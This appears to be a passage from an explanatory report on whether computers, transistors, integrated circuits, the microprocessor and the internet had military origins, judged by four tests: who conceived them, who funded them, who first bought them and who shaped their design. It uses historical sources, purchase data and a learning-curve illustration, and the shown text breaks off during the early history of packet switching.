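# Dual-use technology and the military origins of consumer computing

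## What do "dual-use", "general-purpose" and "military origin" mean?

Dual-use technology is technology with both civilian and military applications. Computers, semiconductors, jet engines and satellite navigation are the standard examples. According to a familiar account, armed forces, chiefly those of the United States, developed these technologies during the Second World War and the Cold War, and civilians began using them afterwards. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, was developed largely by companies for commercial markets, and armed forces now use what those companies made. Whether the older history offers any guide to governing AI depends on how much of the familiar account is true, which is hard to judge because its main terms have several meanings.

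Take the claim that the internet was a military invention. Someone who makes it may mean any of four things:

1. The military conceived the technology: the idea came from the armed forces, or from people they had engaged to solve a military problem.
2. The military paid for its development, whoever had the idea.
3. The military was its first large buyer, so that early producers could count on sales before a civilian market existed.
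4. The military shaped its design, so that the version civilians received still reflects military requirements.

"Military origin" can refer to any of these, and a technology may meet one test and fail the rest. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, a lecture on a book of the same title, the economist Ruttan (2006) discussed six American industries that grew up with military money, and the four answers differ among them. The Wright brothers invented their aeroplane without a military sponsor, and the Army Signal Corps became a customer in 1907, according to Ruttan. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, made the first working transistor in December 1947 while looking for better components for communication systems. The Army became involved later, and by 1953 the Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development. As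 late as 1960, defence buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales.

A military decision influenced the design of civilian nuclear reactors. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. That led directly to the choice of a similar reactor for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and water-cooled reactors became the industry standard in the 1960s. The internet grew out of a network that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, set up in the late 1960s. This shows who paid at the start, but not whose idea the network was, who bought the equipment and services that followed, or what purposes guided the engineers.

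Much of the literature does not separate these questions. The book version of Ruttan's argument uses "military and defense-related procurement" to mean research, development and purchasing combined, and includes spending by two civilian agencies, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. That is reasonable for an economist interested in the total effect of public money. But Ruttan also reports, in a footnote, Kira Markiewicz and David Mowery's view that federal purchases often helped an industry more than federal research grants did. Testing that claim requires separating the buyer from the funder.

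### Two senses of "dual-use"

The four tests concern a technology's past, whereas "dual-use" concerns what people can do with it. Ruttan says the private sector alone carried out the initial development of electric power, with Thomas Edison's research team at Menlo Park prominent from 1876. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) describe how armies and navies adopted electricity for wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Electric power is therefore dual-use, but it has no military origin in any of the four senses.

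The term "dual-use" is a second source of ambiguity. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) distinguish a narrow sense from a wide one. People who work on arms control and export control (the legal requirement to obtain a licence before selling or sending an item or know-how abroad) generally mean technology with civilian and military uses. In wider discussions of science and society, the term covers anything with a good or harmless primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary one. The two senses overlap but are not the same, since a criminal who turns a hobby drone into a weapon is using it harmfully but not militarily, and an army that buys weather forecasts is making a military use of them that few would call harmful. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the wide sense for robotics, though they add that military use is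 not necessarily misuse. The history of computing mostly concerns the narrow sense, which is what "dual-use" means in this report unless otherwise stated.

Even in the narrow sense of "dual-use", definitions differ on how much civilian use is required. Under a 1992 US statute, a product, service or process need only be capable of meeting both military and non-military requirements. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon's research agency, requires that the item satisfy military needs and be commercially viable in a competitive market. Equipment that civilians could use but would never buy because it costs too much is therefore dual-use under the statute but not under the survey's definition.

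### From spin-off to dual-use

Sources disagree about when the term "dual-use" arose. Righetti and Boulanin credit the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, with coining it in the 1990s. Keselman and Murray (2025), in *Dual-Use Is a Strategy, Not a Category (Nor a Trap)*, place its origin in the years after the Second World War, when it referred to a small set of nuclear materials that could be used in either weapons or power stations. The 1990s date looks doubtful, because White and colleagues already called dual-use "a well-worn term of art" in March 1996 and referred to a decade of writing on the subject. Both accounts tie the term to weapons of mass destruction, although it was economic disputes that made it common in Washington.

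Those quarrels began with an older idea, spin-off, meaning the civilian use of technology first developed for the military. The microwave oven, which came out of radar research, is the classic example. For most of the Cold War, spin-off happened by accident and American policy did little to promote it. Bailey (1993), an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon's Industrial College of the Armed Forces, called the classic concept flawed in *Dual Use Technology* because little technology had moved across without deliberate effort. This was partly because of the law. Until 1980 the government owned the inventions it funded and offered nonexclusive licenses to anyone, so no firm could gain an advantage by paying to turn one into a product, and some inventions went unused.

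Congress changed this piece by piece. In 1980 one act gave universities some control over patents from federally funded work, and another required federal laboratories to set up programmes for passing technology to industry. Later acts funded research by small businesses, made research consortia easier to form and let federal laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies. As late as 1989, statutes used the phrase "technology transfer", which implied that the government had the technology and industry lacked it. In 1992 Congress switched to "dual-use" in a law that also set aside $100 million for dual-use technology efforts and required the Pentagon to consider commercially available technology first when choosing suppliers.

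*Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by Lewis Branscomb, Ash Carter (later US Secretary of Defense), John Alic and Gerald Epstein, gave the new outlook its slogan. It defines dual-use technology as technology with "both military and commercial applications", a definition that Bailey quotes, as do White and colleagues. Bailey valued this definition because it doesn't specify which side develops the technology first, or whether the two develop it together. It therefore includes spin-on, the military use of technology first developed for civilian markets. By the mid-1990s, the US Navy was relying on computers that were in effect off-the-shelf Hewlett-Packard machines. According to Ruttan, a commercial field that once drew on military research depends less on military sources as it matures, and the flow of knowledge may reverse.

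White and colleagues divided spin-off and spin-on further. Spin-off can be unplanned, or an agency can pay people to look for civilian applications. Spin-on can be direct, when the military buys a finished commercial product, or indirect, when it pays firms to steer commercial technology towards needs that the military and the firms share. Indirect spin-on makes the funding test harder to interpret, because the military is funding technology that its makers intend for civilian customers.

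The choice between spin-off and spin-on was also political. The Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project covered spin-off, spin-on and joint development from scratch. It began partly as help for defence contractors who needed civilian markets after the Cold War. Congressional Republicans regarded such spending as pork, and after they won the majority, officials refocused the project on spin-on. White and colleagues found that federal laboratories favoured spin-off, while the Pentagon's civilian leaders favoured spin-on, which promised cheaper equipment sooner. According to the survey, a civilian agency that praised spin-on would be arguing for its own abolition.

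### General-purpose technologies, and the trouble with aircraft

Economists group the same inventions under a different category, "general-purpose technology". Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995, and Richard Lipsey and colleagues developed the idea from 1998. Drawing on both, Ding and Dafoe give three criteria. A general-purpose technology has great potential for continual improvement. It becomes pervasive, with a wide variety of uses as well as a wide range of users. A screw does not qualify because it does only one thing, even though almost every industry uses it. A general-purpose technology also has strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that most of the benefit arrives when people redesign other things around it. For example, factories that merely swapped a steam engine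 for an electric motor gained little in energy efficiency, and the large gains in productivity came once they gave each machine its own motor.

According to *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg stressed two features, generality of purpose and the power to prompt further innovation. Other lists are longer. Lipsey and colleagues had four criteria in 1998, the extra one being that the technology makes other inputs, such as labour, more productive. A later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, has six, including the absence of close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject that condition because gas and electricity competed strongly for the household market in the 1930s, though nobody doubts that electricity is a general-purpose technology.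 All the longer lists include improvement, breadth of use and complementarity.

Bekar and colleagues also insist that being general-purpose is a matter of degree and that a technology becomes so over time. They judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious date for the change. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1946, when the electronic computer was still a crude machine with few uses. Evidence of this military funding therefore does not by itself show who made computing general-purpose.

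Ding and Dafoe note that every general-purpose technology is dual-use. Armed forces communicate, calculate, move goods and run machinery like any other large organisation, so a technology that most of an economy uses for many purposes will also have military uses. Not every dual-use technology is general-purpose, however. Enriched uranium is dual-use in the strictest sense, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb, but it has far fewer uses than electricity.

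Scholars disagree about whether aircraft are a general-purpose technology. Ruttan includes them, alongside computers, the internet, nuclear power and the space industries. Ding and Dafoe agree that aircraft improved continually and had strong complementarities, as air forces discovered when they took up strategic bombing, but argue that aircraft propulsion has too limited a variety and range of applications to qualify. They observe that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines. They also cite a systematic survey of published lists of general-purpose technologies, which found none that included aircraft.

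The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Ruttan asks only that a technology have a pervasive effect across a number of industries, which air transport plainly does. Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions, under which a general-purpose technology either "has many uses" across most of the economy or "is widely used" across it. They prefer the second, which admits technologies that the first excludes, including the aeroplane, the railway, the motor vehicle and the three-masted sailing ship. Their support for the wider class weakens Ding and Dafoe's appeal to the lists, but the boundary of that class is still unclear. The economic historian Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, the book in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar developed their theory, asked why ships should count because they can carry almost anything when screws, which go into almost anything, do not. He thought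 Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar had confused inputs that have many uses with outputs that have many uses.

The better definition depends on the question. Ding and Dafoe want to explain why some technologies give an advantage to armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, yet Russia's weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electrification as fully as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe's argument depends on variety of use, so it makes sense to leave out aircraft. Ruttan wants to know which industries military money helped create, so aircraft belong in his study whatever they are called. But the label affects how widely his findings apply. If a general-purpose technology must have varied uses, nuclear power, which mainly generates electricity, looks like an even weaker candidate than aircraft, and the case that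 military money has helped produce general-purpose technologies rests more heavily on computers, semiconductors and the internet.

### Does the label exclude anything?

If all general-purpose technologies are dual-use, and many narrower ones are too, the term may not distinguish much. The Defense Conversion Commission, a Pentagon body, wrote in 1992 that at the generic level most important technologies of the day could be considered dual-use. Keselman and Murray, who advise start-ups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, say that the term has "a diminishing meaning" as a category. They note that few of the technologies the United States lists as critical to its security are useful only for defence, and they prefer to use "dual-use" to describe a company's choice of which market to enter first.

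This objection to the bare label seems right, but it has less force against the idea of overlap, which varies and which people can describe. White and colleagues use a spectrum from purely military to purely commercial applications, and combine it with the stages from a technology's creation to its use in the field. The overlap depends largely on how specifically a technology is described. The Defense Conversion Commission treated imaging sensors as dual-use because surveillance systems, video cameras and robots all use them, but a particular surveillance system built around such a sensor may have no civilian buyer. Some military and civilian requirements also conflict, since a stealth aircraft must avoid radar while an airliner must be visible to air traffic controllers. Scholars of arms control have since proposed two measures of overlap, which are how easily an observer can tell military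 from civilian use and how widely each side has adopted the technology. Both bear on whether civilian and military AI could have separate rules.

Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, applied regression models to patents filed by organisations that serve defence customers, testing whether military technologies spread less readily than civilian ones, as most scholars had supposed. After controlling for other influences on diffusion, he found no statistically significant difference in the rates. This result fits poorly with the view that military technology is isolated from the wider economy. However, patents are public, so the comparison leaves out whatever the armed forces kept secret. The rate at which an invention spreads also does not show who conceived it, paid for it or first bought it.

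## Were computers and chips built for the military?

The first builders of electronic computers worked for governments at war, so the computer looks like the clearest case of a military invention. In Britain, the Post Office telephone engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus, which helped the code-breakers at Bletchley Park read messages between German army headquarters. The first Colossus was working by early 1944, and ten were running when the war in Europe ended. Colossus passes all four tests of military origin: the code-breakers set the problem, the government paid, nobody else bought one, and Flowers built it for a single job. But the British government kept it secret until the 1970s and dismantled most of the machines, so civilian designers could not copy it and inherited very little from it.

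American code-breaking had more commercial influence. In 1946, people who had worked on the Navy's wartime cryptology founded Engineering Research Associates in St Paul, Minnesota (Ruttan, 2005, *Military Procurement and Technology Development*). The Navy and the forerunners of the National Security Agency paid for the company's first computer, which ran in 1950, and the company built twenty of a later model. Remington Rand, an office-equipment manufacturer, bought the company in the early 1950s.

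### ENIAC and the stored program

In June 1943 the US Army contracted with the University of Pennsylvania for ENIAC, an electronic machine to calculate artillery firing tables, the charts gunners use to aim. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert led the design of the machine, which cost about $750,000 and was finished too late for the war. In *Who Paid for Computing Technology?*, the computer scientist Krzyzanowski (2026) dates its first real program to December 1945, two months before the public dedication. The program, run for the Los Alamos nuclear-weapons laboratory, tested whether a thermonuclear bomb was feasible. It used about a million punched cards, and the problem statement is still classified.

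The Army paid for ENIAC, and weapons scientists were its first users, but it is less certain that the idea for it came from the military. The Army supplied the problem, but the idea of calculating with electronic valves already existed in universities. John Atanasoff had built a small electronic calculator at Iowa State College between 1939 and 1942, without military money, to solve sets of linear equations. In 1973 an American judge struck down the ENIAC patent, partly because he found that Mauchly had taken ideas from Atanasoff.

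Later computers are based more on ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, than on ENIAC itself. Engineers had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann began advising the ENIAC team on EDVAC, and together they developed the stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory alongside its data. An operator can change the task by loading different instructions. Almost every computer since has worked this way.

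The economist Mowery (2011) writes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the Army's patent lawyers ruled the basic ideas in von Neumann's description unpatentable because it had circulated so widely. The Army had encouraged this openness. In autumn 1945, officials at its Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed declassifying ENIAC's logical design as soon as the machine worked. Mowery suggests that the American services wanted a large industry and research community to develop computers, and contrasts this with the attitude of the British and Soviet militaries. The Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton also distributed plans for a computer that the Army and Navy helped fund, and other institutions built versions of it.

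Early American computers pass the funding test most easily. Mowery reproduces the economist Kenneth Flamm's list of nineteen machines that government programmes produced between 1945 and 1955. An armed service helped pay for every one. The list covers only government projects, so it cannot show how many computers private firms built or would have built. But Flamm also estimated that federal money covered 59 per cent of computer research and development at seven leading American firms, including IBM, from 1949 to 1959.

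### Whirlwind, SAGE and what IBM gained

Military needs affected design most directly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its Whirlwind project began in 1944, with Navy money, as a flight simulator. A simulator has to respond as quickly as the pilot moves the controls, and the engineers went on to build a general-purpose computer that could work in real time, meaning it could keep up with events outside it. Whirlwind cost $4 million to $5 million, at least five times as much as ENIAC. The Office of Naval Research lost patience with the project, which survived because the Air Force funded it in response to the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

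Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which used storage tubes that failed often and needed constant refreshing. Jay Forrester, who led the project, replaced them with a lattice of tiny magnetic rings, each of which stored one bit as the direction of its magnetism. The machine's speed roughly doubled when the team installed this core memory in August 1953. The rings also kept their contents when the power was off. Core memory remained the standard for about twenty years, including in IBM's main commercial line, so civilian customers used a component that engineers had developed on a military contract.

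The Air Force wanted a real-time computer for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. Operators needed it to detect hostile aircraft, choose interceptors and calculate the paths of anti-aircraft missiles. Each computer had about 49,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 250 tons, and every centre had two so that one could take over if the other failed. SAGE was obsolete by the time the Air Force fully deployed it in 1963, because its designers had planned for bombers and the Soviet Union by then had intercontinental missiles.

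IBM still benefited from SAGE. It built 56 of the computers by Krzyzanowski's count and 54 by Ruttan's, and its staff on the project grew from about 300 at the end of 1953 to more than 7,000 by 1958. Ruttan thinks SAGE was critical to IBM's ability to manufacture commercial computers with transistors. Since the SAGE computers used vacuum tubes, the benefit must have come mainly from what IBM's engineers learned about building large, reliable systems. The Korean War had already drawn IBM into the computer business. Its first computer of this kind, the 701, began as the "Defense Calculator", and the first 701 installed outside the company went to Los Alamos in March 1953.

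Government orders also reduced the risk of serving business customers. A forecast of 250 sales, including 50 to the federal government, influenced IBM's decision to put its 650 computer into full production. IBM eventually sold 1,800, so the expected government sales equalled less than 3 per cent of the total. By 1966 federal installations made up no more than a tenth of the computers in the United States.

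### Census-takers and teashops

IBM, however, had civilian origins, in a firm that Herman Hollerith built on a contract for the US census. His machines, which counted holes in punched cards, cut the time to tabulate the census from eight years for the 1880 count to about two for the 1890 one. For decades afterwards, IBM sold tabulating equipment to offices. The historian Steven Usselman, whom Mowery quotes, argues that the skills IBM already had fitted computers "extraordinarily well". Military contracts enlarged a company that already knew how to make complicated office machines and persuade businesses to use them.

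The Census Bureau was an early customer for computers too. In 1948 it ordered UNIVAC from Eckert and Mauchly's company at a fixed price that covered only a fraction of the cost. The shortfall helped to bankrupt the company. Remington Rand bought what remained in 1950, and the bureau accepted the first UNIVAC in March 1951. UNIVAC is the usual example of a computer built for civilian purposes. Judged by its design, it is a fair one, since a census needs a machine that can sort and count many records. But Flamm lists its source of funds as "Army via census", with the Air Force as a second source, so much of the money was military even though the first customer was a civilian agency.

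LEO, a British computer, is a better example of civilian development. J. Lyons and Company ran a chain of teashops and had a great deal of clerical work. In 1947 two of its managers visited the United States to study office methods and met Herman Goldstine, who had overseen ENIAC for the Army. He told them about a computer project at Cambridge University. Lyons gave the project £3,000 and then built its own machine based on the Cambridge design. By the end of 1951, LEO was valuing the output of the company's bakeries every week. Lyons conceived the application, set the requirements and paid for the machine, with no military funder or buyer. LEO's design still had partly military origins, because the Cambridge machine followed von Neumann's account of EDVAC, a computer the US Army had sponsored.

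### The transistor

Military money arrived later in the history of chips. Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, began a basic research programme on solid materials in the 1930s because he expected the telephone network to outgrow its mechanical relays. The transistor came out of that programme in 1947. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that several historians found no evidence that potential military demand played a significant part in the invention. Demand from the telephone system was large enough to justify the expense.

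Wartime research did contribute to the transistor. American radar researchers had studied the properties of germanium, the material of the first transistors. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, a wartime centre for radar research, supported a group at Purdue University that Bell's researchers regarded as their closest rivals, and the Army Signal Corps continued to fund the group after the war. When William Shockley of Bell Laboratories showed the transistor to senior military researchers in June 1948, he asked a Signal Corps official whether Purdue had already found the same effect and the military had classified it. Purdue had not found it, though the official thought the group was only about six months behind.

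Bell's managers feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor and keep it off civilian markets. They told the military about it only about a week before the public announcement. The armed forces did not try to suppress the transistor, and they helped to spread the technology. Bell held a symposium on it in September 1951 for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. Bell's parent company, AT&T, also had its own reasons to share the technology. The Justice Department had sued AT&T for monopoly in 1949, and the 1956 settlement led it to license its transistor patents cheaply to any company. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, add that AT&T expected other firms to make improvements that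 it could use in the telephone network.

The military's share of the funding for Bell's work is uncertain. Ruttan estimates about half by 1953, while American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy* puts public funding at roughly a quarter, which may be an average over a longer period. Either figure is compatible with a private invention followed by heavy public support. Much of that support was for manufacturing. By 1953 the Pentagon was funding trial production lines at five companies, including AT&T, General Electric and RCA, because early transistors were difficult to make in quantity.

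Military requirements also influenced what transistors were made of. Germanium devices worked only within a narrow range of temperatures, and missiles and aircraft needed a wider one. Texas Instruments produced the first commercial silicon transistor in 1954, and the armed forces quickly adopted it for radar and missiles. Silicon was hard to purify, and output of silicon devices did not overtake that of germanium devices until 1966. Silicon had other advantages, above all the insulating oxide that engineers could grow on its surface, which later made it well suited to integrated circuits. The military was an important early source of demand for silicon, but these advantages would have appealed to civilian buyers too.

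### The integrated circuit: private invention, public purchase

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of material. Slomovic credits the idea to G. W. A. Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, a government defence laboratory, who in 1952 described an electronic circuit in a solid block without connecting wires. On a strict reading of the conception test, the chip therefore has a military origin. But Dummer's proposal was not a working device, and the armed forces had little success when they tried to produce one.

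The American armed services each pursued their own method of shrinking electronics. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which aimed to assemble circuits automatically, but better transistor production had made the method obsolete by the time the project finished. The Army spent $26 million on small standard modules, mainly at RCA. The Air Force favoured "molecular electronics", in which a solid device would do the work of a circuit without recognisable separate parts. Langlois and Steinmueller judge all the technologies that the services promoted to have been failures in hindsight, though they say several looked promising at the time.

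Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in September 1958, without government funding. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent in July 1959 for a version that was much easier to manufacture. Noyce's design used the planar process, a method of making transistors and their connections in flat layers on the surface of a silicon wafer, which Fairchild had developed for its own transistors. A 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, concluded that defence-sponsored projects had directly produced essentially none of the major innovations in semiconductors.

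Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* attributed the birth and growth of the chip largely to Defense Department policy. The claim about growth is easier to accept than the claim about birth. Kilby knew that the military wanted smaller circuits, and Slomovic writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when he did the work. Mowery thinks the company saw commercial possibilities from the beginning, and compares the prospect of military orders to a prize that the company risked its own money to win. In both accounts the armed forces created an incentive, and after Kilby succeeded, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the circuits further.

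Private buyers were doubtful about integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against them for its System/360 computers, announced in 1964. (Ruttan states that the 360 used integrated circuits, but IBM chose an intermediate technology that mounted separate transistors on small ceramic modules.) Two government decisions brought integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon programme would use them, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

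Apollo took roughly 60 per cent of American production of integrated circuits in 1963, according to Krzyzanowski. It bought about 200,000 units of a single Fairchild circuit, whose price fell from $43.50 to between $20 and $30. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer. The military can therefore be called the first buyer of chips only together with NASA, a civilian agency. The Pentagon would pay "almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit", according to the historian Leslie Berlin, quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018).

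### How large was the government's share?

Writers often cite a series in which the government's share of American integrated-circuit shipments falls from 100 per cent in 1962 to 10 per cent in 1978. Krzyzanowski and Mowery both give these figures, which Mowery took from Langlois and Steinmueller and from a 1983 work by Michael Borrus, James Millstein and John Zysman. Slomovic reproduces an older series from the economist John Tilton's 1971 book on the industry. Tilton divided the US Commerce Department's figures for government purchases by figures for total shipments from the Electronic Industries Association, a trade body. He estimated the figures for 1962 to 1964 himself.

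| Year | Tilton's series | The later series |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 94% | |
| 1964 | 85% | |
| 1965 | 72% | 55% |
| 1966 | 53% | |
| 1967 | 43% | |
| 1968 | 37% | |
| 1969 | | 36% |
| 1974 | | 20% |
| 1978 | | 10% |

The two series give different figures for government purchases in 1965, although both put total shipments that year at $79 million. There is no obvious reason for the gap. Both show the government as practically the only customer at first and a minority customer by about 1967. The 100 per cent for 1962 is an estimate for a market worth only $4 million. "Government" in Tilton's figures includes NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency as well as the Pentagon.

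The government's share fell because civilian sales grew faster than government purchases, which were still rising. Those purchases went from about $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, and a 10 per cent share of the 1978 market would have been worth about $208 million. By 2019 governments accounted for 1.3 per cent of world semiconductor demand, according to *2020 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2020), a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. That figure covers all chips worldwide, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier American figures.

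The government was the largest early customer for semiconductors, but it dominated the market only for integrated circuits, and only for about five years. Commerce Department data in Slomovic's study show that its share of American shipments of all semiconductors, including single transistors, was 38 per cent in 1955, peaked at 48 per cent in 1960 and fell to 6 per cent in 1973. These data don't fit Ruttan's claim in his lecture that defence buyers took almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales in 1960, or his statement in the 2005 paper that military, nuclear and space purchasing dominated demand until well into the 1970s.

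The industry's early years nevertheless fit Markiewicz and Mowery's view that purchases helped more than research grants. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales. The Pentagon gave most of the research money to established makers of electronic components but was willing to buy from newcomers. It also required a "second source" for each circuit, another American company that could make an identical part if the original supplier failed, so suppliers had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a business-history paper on the years from 1940 to 1965, describes the armed forces as entrepreneurs that paid for research and factories and then bought the results with little regard to price. That description fits the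 transistor well, but research was the least successful part of the military's effort on the integrated circuit.

### The learning curve

Early purchases at high prices can help later customers because manufacturers become better at making a product as they make more of it. Engineers and economists call the relationship between a product's unit cost and the total number made since production began a learning curve. Tilton found that each doubling of that total reduced the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 per cent.

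If the reduction at each doubling is r, and n is the number of doublings, the rule is:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a chip costs $43.50, the early price of Apollo's Fairchild circuit, and costs fall by 25 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. After one doubling the cost is $43.50 × 0.75, or about $32.60. After two, when cumulative output has risen fourfold, it is $43.50 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about $24.50. Tilton's lower and upper rates would give about $27.80 and $21.30 after two doublings, so the whole range lies within the $20 to $30 that NASA later paid. This only illustrates the rule, because $43.50 was a price and the manufacturer's cost may have been quite different.

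An early buyer has a disproportionate effect on price because total output doubles quickly when it is small. A factory that has made 1,000 chips doubles its output twice by making another 3,000, while one that has made a million must make another three million. Most of the fall in price still had to come from sales to other customers. If the price falls 25 per cent with each doubling, bringing a $43.50 chip down to $1 takes about thirteen doublings, or nearly nine thousand times the original output.

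The savings came largely from higher yield, the proportion of chips that work. Factories make many chips together on a single wafer of silicon, and processing the wafer costs much the same however many of them work. Slomovic reproduces industry estimates that about 9 per cent of the chips made to a typical new design survived manufacture and testing, against about 26 per cent for a mature one. If nothing else changed, that improvement would cut the cost of each working chip by about two-thirds. Larger wafers, more circuits per wafer and the companies' decision to move assembly to countries with lower wages cut it further.

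The curve does not by itself prove that the orders caused the savings. Falling costs also raise sales, and knowledge from outside the factory improves with time and can lower costs too. But there were hardly any private sales in 1962 and 1963, so it is reasonable to credit the government's orders with most of the progress in those years.

### The microprocessor and the personal computer

By the end of the 1960s chips were cheap enough for consumer goods. Japanese semiconductor makers had depended on consumer electronics from early on, and in 1968 these products accounted for 70 per cent of their market, according to Langlois and Steinmueller. In 1969 a Japanese calculator company, Busicom, asked Intel, a young firm that Noyce had co-founded, to make a set of specialised chips for its machines. Intel's engineers proposed a general-purpose processor that could do the same work by running a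 program. This became the 4004, Intel's first microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip and went on sale in 1971. Busicom was the first customer and helped pay for the development, and the chip did not have to meet a military specification.

The first commercially successful personal computers were made for hobbyists. In January 1975 MITS, a small firm in New Mexico, began advertising the Altair 8800, a kit that used an Intel processor. Enthusiasts formed clubs to share programs and parts, and Apple's founders met other builders at one of them, the Homebrew Computer Club in California. Neither the kits nor the companies that followed depended on military customers.

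The Pentagon helped to pay for ideas that became central to how people operate personal computers, though none of them answered a specifically military need. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used money from ARPA, the Air Force and NASA to develop the mouse, linked documents and a screen that users could divide into independent regions. Engelbart wanted to help people work on complicated problems together, and he demonstrated all three features in December 1968. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto then hired people from laboratories that ARPA had funded, along with Bob Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office. Steve Jobs of Apple visited the centre twice in December 1979, and Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse and windows to a mass market in 1984.

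### The score on the four tests

| Technology | Did the military conceive it? | Did it pay for development? | Was it the first large buyer? | Did it shape the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computer | In part. It set the problem, and university engineers supplied most of the ideas. | Yes in the United States; no for LEO. | Yes, with weapons laboratories; the census followed quickly. | Yes for real-time computing and core memory, much less for office machines. |
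| Transistor | No | Not the invention, but much of the later development and production engineering. | It was a large early buyer, though never of most semiconductors after 1955. | In part, through its demand for silicon. |
| Integrated circuit | No, apart from Dummer's early proposal. | Not the invention; it supported later development. | Yes, together with NASA. | In part, through its demands for small size and reliability. |
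| Microprocessor and personal computer | No | No for the chip and the kits; yes for research on the mouse and windows. | No | No |

The design column is the most open to dispute. Historians such as Thomas Misa, on the transistor, and Paul Edwards, on computers, see a larger military influence than the table shows. Whether either technology needed military money is a separate question. The results also depend on where one draws the boundary of each technology. The personal computer has a military origin if it is counted as a late version of ENIAC, but not if its history starts with Busicom's calculator. In either case, orders for moon rockets and missiles first brought down the price of the chips inside it.

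## Were the internet, satellite navigation and the smartphone built for the military?

Official accounts often treat the internet as the leading example of a military invention adopted by civilians. NATO's *Military inventions that we use every day* lists it first, ahead of satellite navigation, duct tape and cargo trousers. Kozaryn (2000), in *All Benefit From DoD-Industrial Dual-Use Partnerships*, an article for the Pentagon's press service, traced the internet to the armed forces' need for worldwide communication. Journalists also linked its origins to the threat of nuclear war. TIME's *First Nation in Cyberspace* opens in the mid-1960s, with the Pentagon considering how to issue orders after an attack had destroyed the telephone exchanges.

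An engineer at the RAND Corporation designed a network to survive a nuclear attack, but nobody built it. A few years later, ARPA built a different network, ARPANET, for another purpose. The story that the internet was built to survive a nuclear attack merges these two projects.

### Two inventors of packet switching

Both networks relied on packet switching. Ordinary telephone calls in the 1960s used circuit switching, in which the exchanges reserved a line between two callers for the whole call, even while neither of them spoke. A packet-switched network cuts each message into short blocks, each with its destination address, a sequence number and a code for detecting errors. A small computer at each junction briefly stores the block, checks it and sends it along whichever suitable line is free. The computer at the far end puts the blocks back in order, and the network resends any that arrive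 damaged. Many users can therefore share one line, and a message can still get through when part of the network fails.

Paul Baran wanted a network that would keep working after losing many of its parts. He joined RAND, which the US Air Force had helped to establish, in 1959. In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, Baran (2002) recalled that American nuclear forces then depended on shortwave radio, which a high-altitude explosion could disrupt for hours, and on AT&T's telephone system, which had few switching centres. Simulations showed that an attack on those forces would disable long-distance telephone service even if the telephone system was not a target. Baran thought this made the Cold War more dangerous, because commanders who expected to lose contact had a reason to fire quickly.

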